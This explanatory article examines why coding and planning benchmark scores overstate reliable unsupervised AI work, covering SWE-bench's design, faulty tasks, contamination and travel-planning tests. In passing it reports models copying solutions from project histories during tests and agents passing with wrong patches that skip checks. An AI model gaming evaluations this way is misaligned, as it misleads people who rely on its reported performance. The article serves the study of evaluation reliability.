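# The gap between AI benchmark results and reliable unsupervised work

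## What does it take to finish a coding job without supervision?

An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of text, code and other data to produce text or code in response to a request. An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can open a file or run a command, take in the result, and act again. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks have risen very fast since 2023, but people who give agents ordinary work still check and correct the results, and sometimes redo the work.

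Software repair is a good place to study this gap because many programmers work in public. Anyone can read the original bug report, the proposed fix and the discussion of it, and researchers have turned these records into benchmarks.

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Yet on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rival company OpenAI estimated that its agents finished only 46% without human intervention in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). How can the same technology help solve the most famous problem in mathematics and still fail, or need intervention,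 on more than half of these tasks?

### One bug, from report to release

Suppose a few volunteers maintain a small Python code library that reads calendar files and lists the appointments in them. Other programmers use it in their apps. A user posts an issue (an entry in the project's public list of bug reports and requests): "Weekly meetings show up at the wrong time."

The complaint leaves out how far off the time is, which time zone the user is in, and when the problem started. Whoever takes the job has to work out what the user expected to see and then ask for the rest. A day later, the user replies that they live in Berlin and that the library has listed their 10:00 meeting at 9:00 since the end of October.

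The next step is to reproduce the fault on demand on one's own machine. This requires a working installation of the library, with the right versions of everything it depends on, and a calendar file containing a single weekly meeting. The meeting appears at 10:00 until the Sunday when Germany puts its clocks back, and at 9:00 from then on. After that, the cause is not hard to find. The library converts the first meeting to universal time, repeatedly adds seven 24-hour days, and converts each result back to Berlin time. The week in which the clocks go back is an hour longer than seven 24-hour days, so every meeting after the change comes out an hour early.

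Three fixes would satisfy the user. The quickest takes two lines and adds the lost hour back where the library prints its list, but the reminder function, which relies on the same faulty times, would still be wrong. Another uses an outside package to handle repeating dates, but the volunteers decided years ago not to depend on outside packages, a decision recorded only in an old discussion thread. The third counts the weeks in local time and converts afterwards. This fix suits the project, but a newcomer couldn't learn that from the complaint or the faulty function.

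The fix takes perhaps fifteen lines. It also needs tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. One test covers Berlin in October and fails on the old code but passes on the new. Another covers the clock change in spring, and a third covers a country that never changes its clocks. Whoever wrote the fix then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed change that others review before it becomes part of the code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), the checks that the project runs automatically on every proposed change. CI fails because the fix calls a function that is missing from the oldest version of Python the project supports.

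Once the author has fixed that, the change is read by a maintainer, one of the people who are responsible for the project and decide what goes into it. The maintainer asks what happens to a weekly 2:30 meeting on the spring night when the clocks jump from 2:00 to 3:00, and why the author wrote a new helper function when the project already has one that does the same thing. The author handles the clock change and switches to the existing helper, and the maintainer merges the pull request, which means accepting it into the project's main code.

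A week after the release, an app developer reports that winter meetings now appear an hour late. The app had been adding the missing hour to make up for the old bug. Somebody has to notice this message, connect it with the fix, and decide whether to warn users or withdraw the release.

To finish the job without supervision, an agent has to do all of this with nobody prompting, correcting or rescuing it.

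### Which of these steps a benchmark contains

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench, the benchmark that set the pattern for testing agents on bug fixes. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped every case where no test went from failing to passing or where the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

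For each task, the system under test receives the text of the issue and a complete copy of the code. It returns a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. An automated grader applies the patch and runs the task's tests. The task counts as resolved if the patch applies and every test passes. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists a family of successors that extend this method to Java and other languages, to bugs that involve images, and to larger and longer jobs.

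Set against the calendar bug, the basic recipe covers the middle of the job and little of either end.

| Step in the real job | In a SWE-bench-style task |
|---|---|
| Understand the complaint | The agent's job, from the written report alone |
| Ask for what is missing | Absent: there is nobody to ask |
| Install the software | Ready-made |
| Reproduce the fault | Open to an agent with tools, but earns no marks |
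| Find the cause | The agent's job |
| Choose a fix that suits the project | The agent's choice, marked only by whether tests pass |
| Write the fix | The agent's job |
| Write tests | Earns no marks: the grader uses tests from the original fix |
| Pass CI | One run of the task's tests stands in for it |
| Answer review comments | Absent |
| Get the change merged | Absent |
| Watch for breakage | Absent, though the grader also runs older tests |

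The ready-made steps can affect the score a good deal, as the original experiments showed. The models of 2023 could not read a whole project at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files for them. With those files, Claude 2, the best model they tried, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the human fix had changed, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the change. The score tripled because the researchers had done part of the job by locating the code to change. Present-day agents search the code themselves, and these percentages are long out of date.

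The wording of the complaint can also differ between benchmarks and real work. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains that the original SWE-bench tasks included vague descriptions, overly specific tests and software that was complicated to set up, and that OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, to deal with these problems. This improves the benchmark as a measuring instrument, since a score means little if the task is impossible to understand. But people do send reports like "Weekly meetings show up at the wrong time", which a careful editor would strike out.

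The way the tasks were created also helps the model, though less visibly. Every task has a solution that a maintainer once merged and a test that the solution passes. Real issues may have neither, because some are duplicates or misunderstandings and others ask for a feature the project does not want. The right response to those is to change nothing and explain why.

Benchmark builders know about these limits and have practical reasons for them. Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks that were too hard for the models of the day but had answers that were easy to verify, and running tests is easier than staging a conversation with a confused user. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the approach to seven languages with 1,632 tasks, lists setting up software, reproducing bugs, testing and maintenance among the work its makers still hope to add. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure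 AI performance*, writes that benchmark tasks in general are mostly well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks at work depend on other tasks, their goals change, and people may disagree about whether they were done well.

Users' complaints about agents tend to be about the missing steps. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that models struggle to infer what the user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change, so people have to intervene. In the calendar case, these would be the one-line complaint, the forgotten rule about outside packages, and the app that was adding its own hour. Cognition was introducing its own benchmark, so it had a reason to find fault with existing ones. But it also sells a coding agent, Devin, and publicizing this weakness could hurt sales, which makes the admission easier to believe.

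In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Alex Gu observes that every company's code differs a little from the public code on which models learn. As a result, the article says, models write plausible-looking code that breaks the company's own rules or fails CI. The article appeared in July 2025, several generations of models ago. But in late November 2026, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's newest model will solve extremely hard problems and also find it extremely hard to tell what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought models no longer had. This is one writer's judgment of one model, so it does not establish a trend.

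### Three things that "solve" can mean

Much of the disagreement about what AI can do comes from the word "solve", which can mean that a system can do a task at least once (capability), does it nearly every time (reliability), or does it with no help from a person after the first instruction (autonomy).

Suppose an engineer gives the calendar bug to an agent twenty times, starting afresh each time. Nine runs end in a fix that the maintainers would merge. In the other eleven, the agent adds the hour back at the printing stage or installs the outside package, and stops there. Seven of the nine good runs succeed only after the engineer steps in, either to mention that the trouble began when the clocks changed or to point out the rule about packages.

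A company selling the agent could truthfully say it can fix the bug, since a single good run establishes capability. But the agent is not reliable. It succeeds in nine of its twenty runs (45%) with an engineer at hand, and in only two of twenty when left to itself. Someone who hands over the bug and goes home will find a sound fix in the morning one time in ten. Even with an engineer at hand, somebody has to read all twenty patches to find the nine good ones, because the Berlin test doesn't exist until somebody writes it.

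An agent can also be reliable without being autonomous, if it always needs the same hint and always succeeds once it has it. Another might be autonomous but unreliable, working entirely alone and getting a third of its fixes right. Which is more useful depends on the job, and mostly on how much effort it takes to give a hint compared with how much harm an undetected mistake would do.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three to measure, because people step in for different reasons. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into service. The engineer's approval is in a sense a human intervention, but it concerns who has the authority to decide and isn't evidence that Claude couldn't do the repair. A hint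 about the clocks is different, because without it the work would have been wrong. A success rate alone can hide both kinds of intervention. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that, of the tasks its own agents had completed successfully in the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had involved at least one human intervention.

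## Which simple tasks were said to be beyond AI, and what became of those claims?

Skeptics often cite simple tasks that AI cannot do, while enthusiasts cite hard ones it has just done. Neither side usually says whether it means capability, reliability or autonomy, so many of these claims are hard to check later. A few are specific enough to track from the day they were made.

### The bird and the sliding puzzle

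On September 24, 2014, the webcomic xkcd ran a strip about a photo app. One character wants the app to check whether the user is in a national park, and the programmer says that will take a few hours. When the character also wants it to check whether the photo is of a bird, the programmer asks for a research team and five years.

The caption of the XKCD strip "Tasks" presents checking whether a photo shows a bird as "virtually impossible", although the programmer in the strip thinks a research team might manage it in five years. Research teams did later manage it. On the strip's tenth birthday, *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* (Willison, 2024) called the check trivially easy and listed several kinds of ready-made model that could do it. The post also described language models as "terrible at maths", a description that is now out of date.

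Kaj Sotala's (2025) claim in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* is harder to dismiss as outdated. Sotala collected tasks that the models of early 2025 failed, many of which an elementary school child could do. One model repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy. Another, helping to write a story, had a character touch an object in her jacket pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet.

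The sliding puzzle is the clearest item on the list. Six pieces with names such as Sun, Leaf and Snake sit on a three-by-three board, and a piece can move one square up, down or sideways into an empty square. Sotala gave the models a starting position and a target, and asked for the smallest number of moves between them. Fewer than 15 is impossible, because the distances from each piece to its target square add up to 15. An online solver found a solution of exactly that length.

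All five models that Sotala tried got the puzzle wrong. In Claude Sonnet 3.7's answer, one piece vanished from the board and reappeared when another vanished. The other four models each moved a piece diagonally, and GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the minimum. Claude solved the puzzle when Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general and then gave it the same two positions. It wrote a short program, ran it, and found the 15-move solution.

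Sotala warned in advance against making much of later successes, because AI companies might read the post and fix these particular failures, and training a model to do any one of the tasks would be easy. Sotala was bothered that all of the models' other training had not been enough for them to do the tasks. Even if a future model passed every item on the list, Sotala wrote, that would be no evidence that it was closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can cope with new problems as broadly as people do.

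Nobody seems to have published a retest of the list on late-2026 models. Today's agents routinely write and run code, so they could probably solve the puzzle easily, but under Sotala's own rule that would not settle the question.

The rule is sensible, since a published puzzle can end up in the next model's training data. But it means that no result on Sotala's own examples can count against the claim, which is really about simple tasks that nobody has trained the model to do. To test that, someone would have to write new puzzles after each new model came out. One person whom Sotala quotes had done something similar, writing ten logic puzzles and deciding to "freak out" if models ever solved them. About two years later, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved two and OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved three. The puzzle writer thought most smart people would solve all ten but had never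 tried them on anyone, so there was no human score for comparison.

### The Riemann hypothesis and a weekend in Boston

Steve Newman's *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* (2025) opens with a remark by Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could "reliably plan me a weekend trip to Boston". Newman suspected that everyday planning was hard for reasons that benchmarks did not measure. Planning a child's summer, for example, requires deciding whom to consult and when to follow up, then fitting together hundreds of dates, ages and locations without a mistake.

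The mathematical half of the remark came true in less than two years. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

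Hardly anyone expected this proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve it, although the attempt produced a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* told readers that the solution was no closer than it had been a week earlier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that even a week before the proof, forecasters expected to wait until 2035.

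The trip to Boston is harder to score. Several research groups now test AI systems on travel planning, and the systems' scores have risen from a very low start. On TravelPlanner, an early benchmark, 0.6% of the plans made by an agent running on GPT-4-Turbo passed every check (cited in *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

The tests of 2026 are stricter. *WorldTravel* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 150 trips to European cities in which each decision limits the next. In one example, a 10:00 entry to the Louvre and a gallery that closes at 13:00 leave only a short gap for lunch before a 15:20 train. A plan passes if it breaks none of the timing rules. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to look up the facts themselves and keep a trip of several days within limits of time and money. Alibaba's Qwen team, which built the test, publishes a leaderboard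 (Qwen, 2026). Qi and colleagues' own test, TREK, has 533 trips that are possible and 267 that are not. A plan for a possible trip passes only if it meets every requirement, including some that the traveler hasn't mentioned.

| Test | Best system tested | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldTravel*, details supplied as text | GPT-5.2 | 32.7% |
| *WorldTravel*, details read from web pages | GPT-5.2 | 19.3% |
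| DeepPlanning travel tasks, from Qwen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5% |
| TREK possible trips, from Qi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 46.2% |

These figures count whole trips, and scores for parts of a trip are much higher. On DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the composite of its travel checks (85.8 against 83.2), but it got only 35.0% of whole trips right. One impossible connection leaves a traveller stranded, even if the rest of the plan is excellent. *LiveGeo* (2026), published in November, found a larger gap of this kind. Two of Google's Gemini models scored 97.1% on judging whether a journey was feasible, but only about 19–21% on most checks of the route they then proposed.

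GPT-5.6 did most of the job well on TREK. It invented no flights or hotels on 94.9% of tasks, and it turned down 97.0% of the impossible trips for the right reason. It mainly fell short on unstated needs, such as the facilities that a disabled traveler or a family with children would want, which it missed in 53.7% of the trips where they mattered. This part of the test is open to question, because it has a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveler and an agent loses marks for failing to guess what is on it, whereas a human travel agent would ask. But when *Trip+* (2026) tested planning as a conversation, it found that models still misjudged when to ask a question, when to start planning and when to report that a trip was impossible. They also lost track of what the user had said earlier.

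On this evidence, Morris's remark has held up, with two reservations. None of these scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. The trips are also harder to plan than a weekend in Boston. *WorldTravel* deliberately blocked time slots, often until only one valid itinerary was left, and people tested on a sample of 30 trips succeeded only 77.86% of the time. If "reliably" means doing as well as a careful person, the target on that test is about 78% rather than 100%.

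The two halves of the remark also use "solve" differently. A system needs to prove the Riemann hypothesis only once, however many attempts fail and however much help it gets. Claude had a lot of help with the claimed proof. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Golden (2026) reports in *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, but the two had been working on it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts this long, expert-guided effort with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. A travel planner has to be right nearly every time, without months of guidance from its customers. Morris's comparison sounds strange partly because it sets capability with expert help against reliability without it.

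### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

People who take AI progress seriously can also underestimate it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) revisits a January 14 forecast of AI agents' time horizon, the length of software task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The longest measured horizon in January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the trend since 2019 continued, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

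Seven weeks later, Cotra no longer believed it. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after its predecessor, and METR, the evaluation organization where Cotra now works, estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Events had not yet refuted the January forecast, since the new estimate of 12 hours was still below the forecast's 24. The estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to give the model trouble. Cotra abandoned the forecast because ten months were left and, at the recent pace of progress, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She was right to change her mind, even on incomplete evidence.

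The details behind the 12-hour figure show how easy it is to overclaim in the other direction. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them (74%) at least some of the time and four (21%) reliably. From the same runs, an enthusiast could report that AI can now do 74% of day-long programming jobs, and a skeptic could report 21%.

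### Who moved the goalposts?

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who said, less than a week after the news of the Riemann proof, that AI is incapable of genuine creativity because no AI had ever come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström, who had said at a September 2025 seminar that AI was the better bet to solve the problem, considers this a frantic moving of goalposts.

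This may be a case of moving the goalposts, but proving it requires knowing the researcher's earlier standard, and the anecdote doesn't show that this researcher would ever have accepted a proof as a sign of creativity. When one skeptic proposes a new test after AI passes someone else's, skeptics as a group may seem to be changing their standards even though each person has been consistent.

Enthusiasts also change the standard, by treating one success as representative of a whole field. The Riemann hypothesis is a strong example because, as Yudkowsky points out, people had named it as a warning sign for three decades, so nobody can say that he picked it after the event. He then infers that the methods behind the proof should generalize to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". One proof is weak evidence for such a broad claim. A program with fixed rules can test every trip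 in TREK, and GPT-5.6 failed more than half of the possible ones in the same year. The methods may well extend to such tasks in time, but that has to be shown for each task.

There are good reasons to replace a test. One is that systems can pass it and still be unable to do the broader task that a test usually represents. *WorldTravel*, for instance, criticized TravelPlanner because its tasks had only about three constraints each, which an agent could often deal with one at a time. The constraints on a real trip are more interdependent. That would be a fault in the test whatever the latest model scored. METR's tasks have a different problem. They are becoming too easy for the best models and can hardly distinguish between them. In either case, anyone who drops the old test should still concede what systems achieved on it. Someone who said in 2014 that software could not recognize birds was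 wrong, even if the task turned out to require much less general intelligence than people had supposed.

By that standard, the researcher in Häggström's story would have to argue that a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without creativity. A mathematician who commented on Newman's post in 2025 thought that no human could. The commenter believed that anyone who settled a major conjecture would have to show judgment, insight and the ability to manage complexity, though an AI might conceivably do it by brute force, as in chess. For now it is difficult to say which of these happened. According to Torres, written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas from it.

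### What to settle before making the claim

Most of these disputes would be shorter if the original claims had been more specific. Morris was joking, but his claim can be turned into a precise bet that, by the end of 2027, no AI system on public sale will be able to plan 100 new weekend trips to American cities so that at least 95 of them work exactly as written. For each trip, the system gets one message from the traveler and may ask up to three questions, and nobody corrects the plan.

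The bet covers a class of tasks, so a skeptic can't win by finding one odd request that goes wrong. The trips are also new, which keeps a company from winning by training its model on Boston. Sotala's claim needs to be tested the same way, with newly written puzzles instead of the published one.

A bet also specifies what help the AI can have, which can decide the result. Claude failed the sliding puzzle when Sotala asked only for the answer, but solved it after a general question about method. Help can also come from software. Qi and colleagues note that language models score much higher on TravelPlanner when researchers attach a solver, a program built to satisfy many constraints at once. A bet could reasonably allow a solver, or even a human expert, as long as the terms include this beforehand.

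Requiring 95 successes in 100 trips is a judgment call, and it is stricter than it sounds, since people managed only 78% on *WorldTravel*'s sample. It would be wise to give the same 100 trips to human planners for comparison. The number of trips also matters, because a system that gets nine trips in ten right still has about a one-in-eight chance of planning 20 in a row without a mistake.

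## What does a passing score on a coding benchmark show?

A coding benchmark specifies in advance the tasks, the help the system gets and what counts as success, which loose claims about AI leave open. On SWE-bench, a pass is good evidence that the agent can navigate a large codebase and change what the code does. But the benchmark sometimes passes wrong patches and fails correct ones.

### How a merged fix becomes a benchmark task

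Suppose the calendar bug were a SWE-bench task. The agent would get the complaint and the unfixed library, but not the human fix or its tests. The Berlin test would be a "fail-to-pass" test, which checks that the bug is gone. The test for a country that never changes its clocks passes both before and after the fix, so it would be a "pass-to-pass" test, which checks that the agent hasn't broken anything else.

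Jimenez and colleagues report that the median task in the original SWE-bench had 51 tests of existing behavior, but about 60% of tasks had only one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that fails before the correct fix and passes after it.

Suppose an agent takes the shortcut and adds the missing hour where the library prints its list. If the Berlin test checks only the printed list, the patch passes, although reminders still go off an hour early. Another agent fixes the bug properly but has to decide what to do with the 2:30 meeting on the night when 2:30 doesn't exist, and it lists the meeting at 3:00. If the maintainers agreed on 3:30 during review and wrote a test for it, this agent fails because it never saw that discussion.

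*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a wrong patch that passed a SWE-bench task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. In that mode, the function that looks for an imaginary part returns a result that Python treats as true for any number. The human fix checks whether the imaginary part is definitely nonzero. The agent's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. The point (1, 2) works again and the tests pass, but SymPy now accepts imaginary points in that mode too.

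To find out how common this is, Wang and his co-authors took the passing patches of three agents and ran every test file in each project, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human fix changed. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers also had a language model write new tests to expose differences between each patch and the human fix. They found differences in 29.6% of the patches, inspected 77 of those, and judged 28.6% of the 77 certainly wrong. Overall, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were incorrect, which raised the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points.

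OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error in a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the request. An agent that meets the request without creating a function of that name fails before the tests check its work.

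### From 2% to 95%

Less than a year after Claude 2 scored 1.96%, the top agents had reached 20% on the original benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI suspected that impossible tasks were holding the scores down. In one task, a solution passed only if it included a warning with the exact wording that contributors had settled on while discussing the fix.

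OpenAI had 93 developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious complaint from any one of them was enough to remove it. This rule eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the rest. The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new version. The new version had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as expected if the developers had removed impossible ones.

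The later scores in this table come from OpenAI's 2026 post and a comparison by R&D World (2026).

| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2 | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench | Top agents | 20% |
| August 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | Best at the time | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Best at the time | 80.9% |
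| April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |

Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, reports that the people who checked the tasks thought 39% would take an experienced engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes. They estimated that another 52% would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and that only three tasks would take more than four hours. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier.

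Brand and Denain wrote that scores near the maximum would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects on their own. Models now score that high. Whether these scores support that conclusion depends on how sound the tasks are and whether the answers were in the models' training data.

### How many of the tasks are broken?

Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in Verified are faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and judged 14 to be faulty. If the other unsolved tasks were faulty at the same rate, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Applying that rate to tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved as well raised the estimate to 10%.

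OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found more. It covered 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution, as in the Pylint example.
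- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description never mentioned. One SymPy task came from a pull request that fixed three bugs. The agent sees the report of one bug, and the tests cover all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above the Epoch estimate. The two groups may have used different standards for calling a task faulty. Both started from tasks that models tended to fail, so neither was looking for tests that accept a wrong patch, as the SymPy test did. The true share of faulty tasks could therefore be higher than either figure.

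OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human, which is hard to reconcile with later scores. An agent that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, failing only 22 or 23 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the 82. Some of the 82 may have been merely hard, and a better model may have worked out from the surrounding code what the tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

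### Had the models seen the answers?

AI companies train their models on public code, and the fixes in SWE-bench are public. Researchers call this overlap "contamination". OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

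OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced details of the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. These examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI published no overall rate, so we don't know how many.

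In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each bug report to a model piece by piece and note when it produced details it had not yet been given. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and every model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is safer to rely on, since a model can sometimes guess which file is at fault.

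The same researchers tested whether this familiarity helped. They disguised the projects by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, and rearranging and rewriting code without changing what it did. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points. The disguise did not lower scores on tasks newer than the models, so the drop probably wasn't just because the disguise made the work harder. But the four included small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, and the drop for a model that scores 95% might be quite different.

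In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) identified tasks whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. When they removed these tasks, the top ten submissions' scores on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The effect shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix. However, "medium" tasks in Verified are those of one to four hours, which make up only about 8% of the benchmark.

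Contamination therefore explains part of the scores, but it can hardly explain the whole rise from 2% to 95%, because even the largest loss that Chen and colleagues measured would leave most of that improvement.

Researchers also disagree about whether a task is flawed when the bug report or its comments include a solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Aleithan and colleagues in which this was true for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain don't consider it a flaw, because real users often suggest a fix. They have a point, but a pass on such a task is weaker evidence that the agent can find the cause of a bug by itself.

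An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Its copy of the project may include later history, which contains the human fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", Epoch's testers delete all history after the date of the bug report and cut off network access.

### The replacement had the same problems

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public set, which has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on that set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

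In this second audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Two of the main flaws, overly strict tests and descriptions that left out requirements, were already known from Verified. Some descriptions were also misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that one task's description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

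The remaining flaw was tests that checked too little, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the review by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The difference matters if such audits are left to AI, because tests that check too little make agents look better than they are.

OpenAI had a motive for disliking SWE-Bench Pro. In June, R&D World's comparison put its GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on the benchmark, far behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%. But a critic with no such stake had objected to the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, in which many tests barely checked the feature the agent was supposed to build. In a task from a project called Flipt, the old code treated "is not one of" as "is one of", and the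 tests still required the wrong answer, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The Decoder reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm replaced it with another benchmark, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

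### What the scores are still good for

Strict tests and missing requirements make agents look worse than they are, while weak tests and leaked answers make them look better. In 2024, OpenAI worried mainly about scores being too low, and GPT-4o's doubled score suggests it was right to. As scores approach 100%, unfair tests can explain fewer lost points. Claude Mythos 5 lost only 4.5 points on Verified, so unfair tests can have lowered its score by at most that much. Weak tests and leaked answers could have raised it by much more.

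Flawed tasks can still help rank models, since every model faces the same ones. None of the error rates found so far could explain the climb from 33% to 81%. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, made a similar point in April 2026 in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He called Verified saturated at 93.9% but said that models below that level still had room to grow. Contamination may also leave a ranking unchanged. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a note from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 after the company excluded problems that showed signs of memorization. However, Anthropic was comparing two of its own models, and a rival trained on different data might have memorized more or fewer of the problems.

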